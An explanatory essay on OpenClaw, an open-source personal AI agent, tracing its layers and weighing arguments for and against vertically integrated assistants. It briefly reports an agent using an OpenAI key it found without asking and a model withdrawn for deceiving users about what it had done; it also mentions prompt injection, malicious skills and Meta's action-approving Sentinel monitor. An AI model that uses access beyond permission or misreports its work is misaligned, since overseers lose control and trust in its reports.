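# OpenClaw and vertical integration in the AI assistant market

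## What OpenClaw is and which layers make up an AI assistant

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on a computer the user controls, takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can manage email, update a calendar, operate a web browser or run commands on the machine. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects one from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another company and can switch to a different one later.

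ChatGPT's maker, by comparison, trains the model, writes the app and keeps the user's history on its own servers. When OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, IBM research scientist Kaoutar El Maghraoui argued in the company's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* that OpenClaw's rise challenged the belief that a capable agent needs one company in control of every part. Others have since asked whether AI laboratories and platform companies can own the personal assistant at all. The answer depends a good deal on what the parts are and who controls each one.

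Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. In the announcement of its present name, he described it as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". It then took names based on "Clawd", a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic made a trademark complaint. Steinberger wrote that the company's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider", while Drew, in *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters*, wrote of "legal threats". Clawdbot became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the code provided they keep the copyright notice. In February, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the project would "live in a foundation" with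 OpenAI's continued support.

### Model, harness and agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training on text, that a computer uses to predict what text should come next. On its own, a model cannot open a calendar or remember yesterday's conversation. *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, from freeCodeCamp, explains that a model has access to the user's history or to any tool only if other software puts them into the text it receives.

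That other software is the harness. It writes the model's instructions, adds whatever the assistant should remember, lists the available tools and sends all of this to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness reaches it through an API, a connection between programs, and the company usually charges more as more text passes through. A model and a harness together make an agent, which can take actions as well as produce text.

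To take an action, the model produces structured text instead of an ordinary reply. This text names a tool and fills in its details, such as the calendar tool and a date. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. Engineers call the cycle a ReAct loop, short for reasoning and acting. The model picks the action but never accesses the calendar directly. The harness does that, using whatever passwords and permissions the user has given it.

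### The parts of OpenClaw

A request enters through a channel, OpenClaw's word for a chat app. To use Telegram, the owner creates a bot through BotFather, Telegram's official account for this, and pastes the bot's secret token into OpenClaw's configuration. The assistant then appears as a contact in the owner's chat list. OpenClaw's *Telegram* guide gives "pairing" as the default rule for private messages, which means a stranger who finds the bot cannot command it until the owner approves the connection.

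The channels connect to the Gateway, the central program, which runs continuously. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single Gateway manages every chat connection and is the only program on the machine that opens a WhatsApp session. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer. Once the owner has approved each device, phones and other computers can connect as "nodes" and give the Gateway access to their cameras, screens or locations.

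The "user's own machine" can range from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, to a rented server on Microsoft's Azure. The installation guides listed beside OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* release notes cover both. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* used virtual machines at Fly.io, a hosting company. On a rented machine, "local" means that the user administers the machine, although someone else owns the disk.

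The agent runtime runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. OpenClaw's developers use the word "harness" only for the code that provides this loop, though in the wider sense the harness also includes the Gateway, the tools and the memory. Early versions of OpenClaw used the loop from Pi, an external open-source library. The developers have since brought the loop in-house, which makes OpenClaw, the best-known example of a loosely assembled assistant, slightly more vertically integrated. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime architecture* now lists no external agent framework among its packages.

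OpenClaw's *Overview* of its capabilities distinguishes tools from skills. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that operates a browser, sends a message or runs a command on the computer. Another tool, called "ask_user", pauses the work until the user makes a decision. If the owner switches a tool off, the model never receives its description. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular job with tools the agent already has. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives scheduling appointments as an example. Strangers publish skills on a public registry called ClawHub. A popular one named Gog, which Firecrawl recommends, covers Gmail, Google Calendar and Google's contacts. OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat such third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before switching them on. Plugins add new components to OpenClaw,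 such as another chat channel or another supplier of models.

What makes the assistant feel like the same assistant from one day to the next is a set of plain-text workspace files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* goes through them one by one:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating rules.
- SOUL.md sets the personality and tone, and IDENTITY.md the name.
- USER.md describes the user: preferences, relationships, current projects.
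- MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions, and a separate file for each day keeps running notes.

The runtime copies most of these files into the model's instructions at the start of a session, so their length matters. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* gives default limits of 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 for all of them together; USER.md has its own limit of 4,000. MEMORY.md loads only in the owner's private conversation, not in group chats. The user can edit any of the files in a text editor or copy them to another computer. Past conversations and login details are stored in databases elsewhere on the disk, so a user who wants to move the whole assistant has to copy those as well. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes the same set of text files in NVIDIA's own product.

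The last layer is the outside model. The user names a supplier and a model in OpenClaw's settings, and either pays through an API key or, in some cases, signs in with an existing subscription. The user can also list fallbacks to use if the preferred model fails. Typing "/model" in the chat switches models without a restart, and the new model reads the same workspace files.

### One request, followed through every layer

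Suppose a user has connected OpenClaw to Telegram, WhatsApp and a Google account, and has chosen Claude as the model, through Anthropic's API. On Monday the user types into Telegram: "Move my dentist's appointment to next week, and tell Maya I can make lunch on Thursday after all."

The message goes from the phone to Telegram's servers, and Telegram keeps a copy. The Gateway collects it by long polling, which means it holds open a request that Telegram answers when something arrives, so no outside computer has to connect to the user's machine. Telegram controls this part of the route and could close the bot's account or change its terms for bots.

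Once the message is on the user's machine, the Gateway checks that it comes from the approved owner and matches it to a conversation. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* says that requests in the same conversation are then queued and run one at a time, so that they cannot interfere with each other. The runtime then assembles the text for the model from OpenClaw's standard instructions, the skills, the tool descriptions, the workspace files and the earlier conversation. MEMORY.md might supply the name of the dental practice, and USER.md Maya's preference for WhatsApp. All of these steps run on the user's machine, under the user's control.

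OpenClaw then sends all of this to Anthropic, including the eighteen words about the dentist and anything the files contain about the user's friends and projects, whether or not it is relevant. Anthropic's terms determine how long it keeps the text. OpenClaw's developers openly say that the program keeps its own records locally, but that model suppliers and chat platforms still see what the user sends them.

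Claude's first output is a request to read the calendar. The runtime, following the Gog skill, fetches Thursday's entry from Google, which stores the calendar and decides which programs may reach it. The entry arrives on the user's machine and goes straight out again to Anthropic, because the model has to see it before it can choose the next step. Now the model asks for the browser. OpenClaw opens the practice's booking page and passes the free times to Anthropic together with the rest of the page's text. (Here a malicious page could slip in instructions of its own, an attack known as prompt injection.)

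Two slots look suitable, so the model calls the "ask_user" tool. The user receives the question through Telegram and picks Tuesday at ten. OpenClaw's browser submits the form. The new booking is stored in the dental practice's system, which the practice controls, and another command to Google updates the calendar entry to match.

Next, the agent messages Maya. A Telegram bot cannot start a conversation with someone who has never written to it, so the agent uses the WhatsApp session that the Gateway keeps open. The message then passes through WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to Maya's phone. Once it is sent, neither the user nor OpenClaw can do much to recall it.

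The model finally writes a short confirmation, the Gateway delivers it over Telegram, and the runtime saves the conversation in a database on the user's machine. The agent may also add a line to that day's notes. The developers advise users to have the assistant write anything that should last, such as a rule never to book the dentist before nine, into AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md, because chat history is an unreliable place to keep it.

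Handling one short message has so far taken at least seven calls to Anthropic, and Telegram, Anthropic, Google, the dental practice and WhatsApp all hold some record of it. Running a model on the user's own hardware would remove only Anthropic from that list.

### Who supplies each layer

Vertical integration means that one company controls successive stages of a product. In IBM's article, El Maghraoui applies the idea to AI agents and lists six layers that a single provider would control: models, memory, tools, interface, execution and security. OpenClaw's parts fit this list fairly well. The chat channels are the interface, the workspace files and databases are the memory, and the Gateway and the runtime handle execution.

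| Layer | Supplier in OpenClaw | Supplier in a fully integrated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model company, at the user's choice, or an open-weight model on the user's hardware | The assistant's maker, with no rival's model on offer |
| Memory | The user, who keeps text files and databases on a machine of their own or a rented one | The maker, which keeps the memory in an account on its servers |
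| Tools | OpenClaw's developers, plus anyone who publishes a skill or plugin | The maker, plus partners it has approved |
| Interface | Telegram, WhatsApp and other chat companies; OpenClaw's own apps as an alternative | The maker's own app or device |
| Execution | OpenClaw's runtime on the user's machine, or a model company's runtime in its place | The maker's runtime, usually on its servers |
| Security | The user, who sets the tool permissions and approvals that OpenClaw provides | The maker, which sets the limits and watches for misuse |

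The right-hand column describes an idealized case, since even the most tightly controlled assistant would have to deal with the dentist's own booking system. The difference in responsibility is real, though, and is clearest in the last row. An integrated maker decides what its agent may access, while OpenClaw leaves much of that decision to the owner, and some of its defaults are permissive. For instance, the agent starts work in a folder called the workspace, but it can reach other files on the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines it to a closed-off area.

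OpenClaw is therefore modular, because different parties supply its layers and the user can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Much of the later argument concerns the assistant layer, which the user deals with directly and which holds the memory and connected accounts and selects the services to use. In an integrated product, this layer belongs to the company that owns the model, whereas in OpenClaw it consists mainly of the Gateway and the workspace files, both of which the user can keep when the model changes.

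Execution is more complicated than the table shows. OpenClaw's *Agent runtimes* explains that the user can replace the built-in loop with one from a model company: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude command-line program or Meta's Muse Code. Codex can take over by default when the user selects an OpenAI model and connects to it in the standard way, whereas Muse Code runs only if the user asks for it. When Codex runs the loop, OpenAI's software determines when to retry and when the answer is finished, supplies its own tools for files and commands, and keeps the primary record of the conversation. OpenClaw keeps a mirror copy and delivers the messages. The Codex records remain on the user's disk, so the assistant isn't handed over entirely to OpenAI, but OpenAI's software does work that the open harness would otherwise do, and a user who never looks at the settings may not notice.

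OpenClaw's openness also does not extend to the model. Anyone can read the Gateway's code, change it and run the result, but most of the strongest models that OpenClaw calls are closed. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, run on servers that their makers choose, and the public cannot download them. OpenClaw does support open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. OpenClaw's developers nonetheless advise users to pick the strongest latest-generation model they can get, and to avoid older or weaker ones for agents that use tools or read untrusted text. The dentist request involves both tools and untrusted text. A user who follows the advice will usually own the files that record Maya's preferences but rent the model that generates messages to her, often from a company that sells its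 own assistant.

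## The case that one company need not control the whole assistant

The argument that OpenClaw counts against vertical integration goes back to a short news article on IBM's website, *OpenClaw: The viral "space lobster" agent testing the limits of vertical integration*, which staff writer Aili McConnon published at the end of January 2026. She drew on an episode of Mixture of Experts, IBM's podcast about AI news. Podcast apps list the episode as *OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, dated 30 January 2026.

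The claim about integration was made by Kaoutar El Maghraoui, one of three panellists, not by IBM as a company. IBM states on the episode's web page, *OpenClaw (Moltbot, Clawdbot)*, that the opinions are the participants' own. The panel discussed OpenClaw for just under twelve minutes. McConnon paraphrases El Maghraoui as saying that OpenClaw's rise challenges the hypothesis that autonomous agents must be vertically integrated for reliability and safety. In the plainer words that McConnon quotes directly, El Maghraoui said that software as open and loosely assembled as OpenClaw can be "incredibly powerful" once it has access to the whole system, and that making useful autonomous agents is "not limited to large enterprises" and can be "community driven".

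El Maghraoui wanted developers to ask which kind of integration matters, and where. She said security makes vertical integration important in some domains, but in others "maybe we don't need that, or it's not as important". She worried most about OpenClaw at work, where a capable agent without proper controls can create serious vulnerabilities. She thought the risk was probably smaller for someone using it privately, especially on a separate device.

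IBM soon revised the article, replacing "vertical integration" in the title with Moltbook, a social network that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched and on which only AI agents may post. IBM kept El Maghraoui's claim and her qualification but cut her prediction that the agents that last would have "hybrid integration", meaning open platforms modular enough to "integrate deeply when needed" and flexible enough to run locally. Her position was milder than the original title suggests.

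The strength of this case depends on how much weight the hypothesis gives to the words "for reliability and safety". A single working counterexample would refute the claim that only an integrated company can make an agent that does useful work. But OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence against the claim that only an integrated company can make an agent people can safely rely on, because people often adopt unsafe software. With the qualification, El Maghraoui concedes much of this second claim, at least for offices.

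IBM sells watsonx Orchestrate, a product for building and managing agents, and advertises it under the article. It therefore gains if customers think they need not buy everything from one AI laboratory. It also gains if they think a free hobby project is too dangerous for the office. In the revised article, Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, says that workplaces are unlikely to deploy OpenClaw soon. That version also describes IBM's partnership with Anthropic, announced in autumn 2025, under which IBM wrote a guide to secure business agents and Anthropic verified it.

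Anthropic is a threat to IBM as well as a partner. In February, Oreskovic (2026) reported on a fall in IBM's shares in a Fortune piece headed "IBM gets the Anthropic treatment". IBM may now have a direct stake in OpenClaw too. Its subsidiary Red Hat announced a product called OpenClaw Enterprise on 29 September 2026, according to Simplify's job-site profile *OpenClaw Foundation*. The announcement came eight months after El Maghraoui's remark, and anyone can check the remark against the software, which is free to download.

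### FitzGerald's stronger version

*OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) treats the matter as settled, whereas El Maghraoui spoke of a challenge to a hypothesis. Jack FitzGerald published the essay in Tech Policy Press in May. He had recently worked on AI and competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly advocacy group, and is more concerned with market power than with engineering.

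FitzGerald begins with OpenClaw's design. Its Gateway can pass the same calendar and preferences to any company's model. He concludes that the model and the software around it are separable, so users could have a real choice at each layer.

He also points to the products that followed. Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI launched equivalents in China, and Nvidia built NemoClaw directly on OpenClaw's framework. NemoClaw uses Nvidia's own Nemotron models by default, although the user can replace them. This slightly weakens his case, because a user who never changes the default has much the same arrangement as the customer of an integrated company, even though the layers are separable.

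An assistant in daily use accumulates facts the user has told it, facts it has inferred, and connections to apps and files. A user who switches to another assistant has to rebuild all of this, and the work grows with each day of use. FitzGerald calls this lock-in "a design choice, not a technical reality", because OpenClaw's workspace files and connections stay in place when the model changes.

FitzGerald is right about anything that fits in a text file, but only tests of switching can settle whether a different model uses the file equally well. If lock-in is a choice, the company that profits from it usually makes that choice. FitzGerald doesn't expect such companies to change course unprompted, and he proposes giving users a right to export their data.

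His other two complaints concern what an integrated company can do once it controls the assistant. One is self-preferencing, which means favouring its own or its partners' products within a service that people take to be neutral. As precedent, he cites the €2.4 billion fine Google received for demoting rival shopping services in its search results. He writes that a search engine at least shows a page of alternatives, whereas an agent often makes a single recommendation and gives little indication of how it chose.

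OpenClaw removes only part of this problem. Suppose the user asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The Gateway's developers have no stake in the answer, but the model still ranks the hotels, and a model company with a commercial partner in travel could train it to favor that partner. OpenClaw lets the user put the same question to another company's model, which an integrated product does not allow, but this mainly helps users who already suspect bias.

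FitzGerald's other complaint is surveillance. Google's Gemini can search a user's photos and read group chats, and ChatGPT can connect to health apps and medical records. FitzGerald argues that advertisers once needed data brokers and tracking cookies to assemble such a profile, and now one company receives it directly. He notes that OpenAI has introduced advertisements to ChatGPT. He proposes that users rotate between model companies, so that none collects a complete record, and run small open-weight models at home for sensitive tasks.

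Rotating among model companies protects the user less than it seems to, because every company still receives the description of the user in USER.md, though each sees only part of what the user does. Four companies might then hold the profile instead of one. Running a model at home is the better part of the advice because no model company sees the text, but the user has to accept a weaker model and judge in advance which tasks are sensitive.

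FitzGerald acknowledges that attackers have used malicious add-ons to steal OpenClaw users' data and have hijacked agents through prompt injection. He accepts that modular designs generally make such problems harder to manage, because no central provider looks after the whole system and users bear more of the responsibility.

FitzGerald also writes that projects like OpenClaw "cannot offer a viable alternative" unless regulators make the gatekeepers provide meaningful access. Meta, for example, blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp, and competition authorities in Italy and Brussels responded with interim measures. A platform that never opens to rivals excludes them without attracting attention. On his account, OpenClaw shows how agents can be designed, but its place in the market depends on regulators.

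### Steinberger's reasons

Peter Steinberger had mostly practical reasons for building OpenClaw as he did. In February 2026 an interviewer from Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, asked him why it had taken off when so many people were already working on assistants. In *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, he answered that it runs on the user's computer. The assistants he had seen ran in the cloud and could do only a few things, whereas a program on the user's own machine can do whatever the user can do there, including dimming the lights or changing the temperature of a bed. One friend asked OpenClaw to search his computer and write an account of his past year, and it found audio diaries he had recorded every Sunday and forgotten.

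Steinberger's favourite example comes from a trip to Marrakesh. He sent a voice message to his early prototype, which he had built to handle only text and images, and it replied about ten seconds later. The agent had inspected the unlabelled file, recognised the audio format and converted it, then used an OpenAI key it found on the machine to have the recording transcribed. The story supports El Maghraoui's remark about full system access, because the ability came from a general-purpose model with full access to a computer, and no company had to plan for it. It also explains some of her unease, because the agent used the key without asking.

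Steinberger kept the memory local partly for privacy. He said that people quickly start using their agents for personal problems, and that his own files contain things he would not want leaked. He also had a competitive reason: chat companies, he said, try to bind users to a "data silo", and a rival company has no way to fetch a user's memories out of ChatGPT. But users must always be able to access their own data, or the product would be useless, so an agent that acts as the user can access it too.

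In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger gave Gmail as an example. He said its approval process is so slow that start-ups sometimes buy other start-ups that have already been through it. His own agent just connects to his account. If Google closed that route, he said, the agent could click through the website instead. But he admitted that the web is "slowly closing down" to agents. Many sites block visitors whose connection comes from a data centre, which is another reason to run an agent from home.

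Steinberger told Fridman that he had installed OpenClaw for a non-technical friend and paid for a Claude subscription of about $100 a month. Within days the friend was building small tools and had moved up to the $200 plan. Anthropic then blocked him because its rules did not allow that use of a subscription, and he signed up with MiniMax, a Chinese model company, for $10 a month. He could keep using OpenClaw after losing access to Claude, which would not have been possible with a fully integrated assistant. However, he had help from Steinberger, OpenClaw's author, to install it, and he changed models because Anthropic forced him to.

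Steinberger told Fridman that OpenClaw was "too important to just give to a company and make it theirs". He did not want to build a company around it himself, either. If he did, he said, and a volunteer offered a feature that businesses pay for, such as an audit log, he would be tempted to keep it for a paid version. But he wanted to reach many more people and thought that teaming up with a laboratory was the fastest way. Within days he had joined OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked whether this was selling out. The project's code stayed open, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it.

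He expected the big model companies to stay powerful despite OpenClaw. When the Y Combinator interviewer suggested that models were becoming interchangeable and asked where the value would end up, he replied that these companies would keep their moat, or protection from competitors, "for the foreseeable future". He said people get used to each new model within weeks and then find the older ones disappointing. Open models were by then about as good as the best closed ones had been a year earlier, but their users constantly complained about them.

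### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on OpenClaw often conflate three claims. The first is that people can build a capable personal agent without any single company controlling all its layers. The second is that such an agent can work well for people with no technical training. The third is that because such an agent exists, no company can own the assistant layer.

OpenClaw proves that an assistant can be built without one company controlling all of it. Steinberger made the first prototype in an hour by connecting WhatsApp to Anthropic's Claude Code. Less than three months after the first code appeared, Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the project on his weblog, counted about 600 contributors. A reviewer at MacStories, a site for Apple enthusiasts, ran it on a spare Mac mini and wrote that it had "fundamentally altered" what he thought a personal assistant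 could be. One working agent is enough to show that this is possible. But the prototype relied on Anthropic for both its model and its harness, and an agent that no single company controls can still depend heavily on several.

The evidence on ordinary use is much weaker. The MacStories reviewer runs a home server, which few people do. A columnist at the technology newsletter Platformer tried OpenClaw in its first weeks of fame and described his disappointment in *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*. In a follow-up, *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he concluded that the promise of an assistant working around the clock had been "a mirage", and that the software was unsafe without "serious technical expertise and oversight". The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but Steinberger's own view was fairly similar. Steinberger told Fridman that he wanted the security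 to be good enough to recommend OpenClaw to his mother before he made it easier to install.

Those judgements date from the first weeks of 2026, and the software has changed a great deal since. They also don't show that integration would have helped. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler (2026) reviews decades of promised assistants, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a concept video, to Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana, and complains that they work for a demonstration or two and then break. Apple and Microsoft controlled far more of their products than Steinberger controls of his, so a lack of integration is unlikely to explain those failures.

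The claim about ownership has the least evidence behind it, because a company could still win most users even when a working alternative exists. N47's *Overhyped product, underhyped pattern* compares OpenClaw to the Altair 8800, a 1970s hobbyist computer that proved an approach but did not win the business market. On that view, OpenClaw may "flame out, get acquired, or remain a hobbyist tool", while its pattern of a local agent and a rented model survives. But a large company could adopt that pattern and own the version most people use.

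Others think that companies will fail at this because of how they make money. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) repeats his prediction from late 2024 that agents for booking travel or negotiating insurance bills will not work if they are "beholden to the same business models" that drive Big Tech. Such agents may serve their users badly, but people might still use them, since most people already use search engines and social networks paid for by advertising. Battelle also doubts that openness will last.

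A weaker version of the ownership claim is easier to defend. An open alternative could limit how badly the owner of a popular assistant treats its users, because dissatisfied users would have somewhere to go. OpenClaw could have this effect without winning the market, provided it stayed good enough, cheap enough and well enough connected to make the threat of leaving credible.

Anyone who wants to get from the claim about building to the other two therefore has to supply further premises. Put as questions, they are these:

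- Does a company that designs the model and the harness together get a better assistant out of it? If the gain is large, most people will accept the loss of control, and OpenClaw will remain a tool for those who mind.
- Can an open agent be made safe for people who cannot judge a skill's code or set permissions sensibly? El Maghraoui's qualification and Platformer's complaint both turn on this.
- How much of the assistant survives a change of model, or a move to another assistant altogether? FitzGerald's case on lock-in assumes that the text files hold most of what matters.
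- Will the model companies go on selling to an independent agent at a price its users can pay? Most of them sell assistants of their own, and Steinberger's friend found out how quickly access can end.
- Will phone makers, chat apps and websites let an outside assistant in? FitzGerald says that they won't without regulation, while Steinberger thinks an agent can usually get in as its user.
- Do enough people want an independent assistant, once Google and Microsoft have put theirs into products that people already have?
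- Can the shared code stay open and independent while companies build on it, pay for it and employ the man who started it?

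## The case for assistants built and run by one company

Sam Altman changed his mind about vertical integration shortly before OpenClaw existed. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said he had always been against it and now thought he "was just wrong about that". He had liked the theory that each company can do one thing and buy the rest from others, but he said it hadn't really worked for OpenAI, which kept having to do more itself than it had expected. He called the iPhone, the technology product he most admired, "extraordinarily vertically integrated".

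Altman was mainly explaining why a research laboratory needed its own data centres. That is a reason to own the layers beneath the model, but not necessarily the memory and chat window above it. He also wanted OpenAI to be people's "personal AI subscription", an AI that gets to know its user and follows them across apps and devices. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core product, has since described the goal as a personal agent that can help "across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

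Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes a similar pitch to investors when he calls the company's approach "full stack", from its own chips up to its products. Anthropic sells its own harness, Claude Code, alongside Claude. Apple is a less clear example because, although it built its business on designing hardware and software together, it agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Google's Gemini.

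Some of the best testimony for integration comes from Steinberger. In February he explained on his blog, steipete, why he was joining OpenAI: "My next mission is to build an agent that even my mum can use." He thought this would require major changes, "a lot more thought" about safety, and work with the newest models and research. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major labs, which showed him unreleased work. He also had less reason to start a company around OpenClaw because he had already spent thirteen years building one.

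Steinberger was explaining his new job and had reason to speak well of his employer, but he was also well placed to know what OpenClaw lacked. His list of what was missing overlaps with the advantages OpenAI and Meta claim for themselves. He did not say that the assistant had to be closed. In the same post, he promised that OpenClaw would support "even more models and companies" and described it as a place for people who want to own their data.

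### One company to answer for safety

If an OpenClaw agent sends the wrong message, the fault may lie with the model, a third-party skill, the Gateway or the owner's settings. Each supplier can blame the others, and OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability for the code. A company that supplies every part has fewer others to blame. It can also test the parts together and fix them for all its users at once.

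Meta relied heavily on this argument when it launched Muse, its personal agent, in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual computer for each user in Meta's cloud, which other people's agents cannot reach. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse, and it must approve any action Muse takes before that action reaches the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. It asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a record of its actions that the user can read.

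Muse would write the message to Maya, the Sentinel would check the attempt to send it, and the user would approve it. OpenClaw can also ask for approval and run in a sandbox, but its owner has to know that these settings matter, whereas Meta made the choices for all its users.

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that he hoped the technical detail would give people a sense of "how much" they could trust the agent. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* judged the design more considered than the usual launch-day assurances. SiliconANGLE was less enthusiastic and described the security features under the heading "Secure by design, sort of".

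The obvious objection is that users have to trust the company. Meta runs the computer that holds their data. It promised a version for later in 2026 encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta's access to data in the original version depends on its own rules. People who run OpenClaw can inspect the Gateway's code, but the rented model behind it is as opaque as Meta's.

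Events at OpenAI in late September gave both sides evidence. On September 28, the company announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that it did so partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The next day, Altman introduced dots, OpenAI's own always-on agents. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he did not mention the scrapped model on stage. But he and other executives took pains that day to reassure users that dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

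OpenAI found a serious fault and cancelled a release because of it, as a responsible supplier should. But OpenAI was also the seller, and its chief executive left the subject out of the sales pitch. The cancellation also protected OpenClaw users, who cannot select a model that OpenAI never released. People who rent a model therefore get much of the benefit of its maker's testing, but they don't get testing of the whole agent with its memory, tools and permissions in place.

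Taking responsibility for an agent might also mean paying when it goes wrong. Meta advertises that purchases through Muse come with cover for lost or damaged items, free returns and a return guarantee on eligible goods. But Link, a payment service from Stripe, provides these protections, so Meta still relies on another company for part of what it promises. The protections also apply only to purchases, so they wouldn't help a user whose agent had sent a private email to the wrong person.

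### Training the model and the harness together

A company that owns both the model and the harness can train the model in the harness it will run in. Engineers set it tasks there, such as rebooking an appointment, and score the results. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns how to use its particular tools, how its memory is laid out, and when to stop and ask. The author of an independent harness can rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions, but can't change the parameters of a closed model.

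OpenAI did this openly in September 2025 with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that it tuned further for programming in its Codex harness. For personal assistants, Meta has come closest to describing the same method. Mark Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company was working so hard on the agentic abilities of its Muse Spark model partly because it saw a big opportunity to ship its own agents. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that "usability improvements" in the new version would be really helpful for personal agents. A month after Muse came out, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented another model as keeping track of what matters to the user through features called Active Memory and Active Focus.

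An integrated company can also see where its agent gets stuck and turn those cases into new practice tasks. Meta, for example, may train on people's interactions unless they opt out. An independent harness that keeps its records on the user's disk provides the privacy Steinberger wanted, but its developer can't learn from most of these cases.

These statements of intent come from people selling a product. They make it plausible that joint training helps, but don't show how much. The designer Mete Polat doubts that joint training explains Muse's success. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026) wrote that all of the core components had existed for over a year in Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw and similar software, and that Muse did nothing a person couldn't have done six months earlier "with a bit of tinkering".

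The argument is also weaker because model companies sell their models for use in other people's software. On its developer site, Meta describes Muse Code, its programming harness, as "Built for Muse Spark", but the same page offers Muse Spark through an API and through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models. A company that sells its model this way has a reason to train it to work well in other people's software too. Defenders of integration can reply that a model that works well in other software might still work best in its maker's own. Comparative tests would be needed to check this, and the results may change with each release.

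An OpenClaw user can also get some of the benefit of a single-company assistant by letting Codex run the loop. The model and loop then come from the same company, and the user keeps the memory files. If joint training matters mostly inside the loop, this arrangement provides most of its benefit. If it matters just as much for how the model uses long-term memory, which is what Meta advertises for Muse Wonder, the user still misses some of that benefit.

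### Setup that anyone can manage

Zuckerberg told investors in July that agents had taken off first among programmers because engineers are technical and "willing to spend time making those agents work". He said a personal agent for billions of people had to be one that "just works out of the box". Meta claimed at launch that Muse had no learning curve. Users install an app or message Muse in WhatsApp, and Meta supplies the computer Muse runs on.

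An OpenClaw user, by contrast, has to supply the machine, connect the accounts and set the permissions, or know someone like Steinberger who will do it for them. After Muse's launch, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, said that most earlier uses of agents were not designed for ordinary people, according to *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

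It is hard to dispute that Muse is easier to start, but it is less clear that ease requires integration. OpenAI is a difficult case for that claim because it owned both the model and the app throughout. Reece (2026), in *Muse's mission*, pointed out that ChatGPT Work also gave each user a cloud server the same size as Muse's, and that hardly anyone knew. He wrote that OpenAI had shipped "all the pieces a few months ago" but had not managed to put them together. He thought Meta did better, with a playful brand, a real computer for each user and a model that was good enough.

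Having one owner does not guarantee a simple product, and may not be needed for one. A hosting company could install OpenClaw, connect a model and sell the result through a single sign-up page. Users would then trust the host with everything, much as Muse users trust Meta, but the host could still offer a choice of models.

Supporters of integrated assistants reply that their simplicity lasts beyond the first ten minutes. When a chat company changes its rules, a model's maker retires an old version, or a skill stops working, somebody has to notice and fix it. The company behind an integrated product has to do this if it wants to keep its customers. A host could do it too, but it would have to keep up with changes in parts it doesn't control and would need money for the servers and the models. Polat, who credits much of Muse's success to its design, adds the condition "as long as you have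 money to play".

### Who pays for the computing

An always-on agent uses a lot of computing, which companies measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. According to 钛媒体, Muse's free allowance is about 100 million tokens a week. On an iPhone, $20 a month buys 500 million a week and $100 a month buys 3 billion. At the rate of the $20 plan, the free allowance is worth about $4 a month to someone who uses all of it. Meta expects most people to stay on the free plan, so it has to recover the money elsewhere.

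Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta will charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The average purchase through Muse was over $200. If the fee were 2 per cent, an illustrative figure, a user who made one such purchase a month would bring in about $4 a month. The fee on a family holiday would cover the cost of serving several users who bought nothing.

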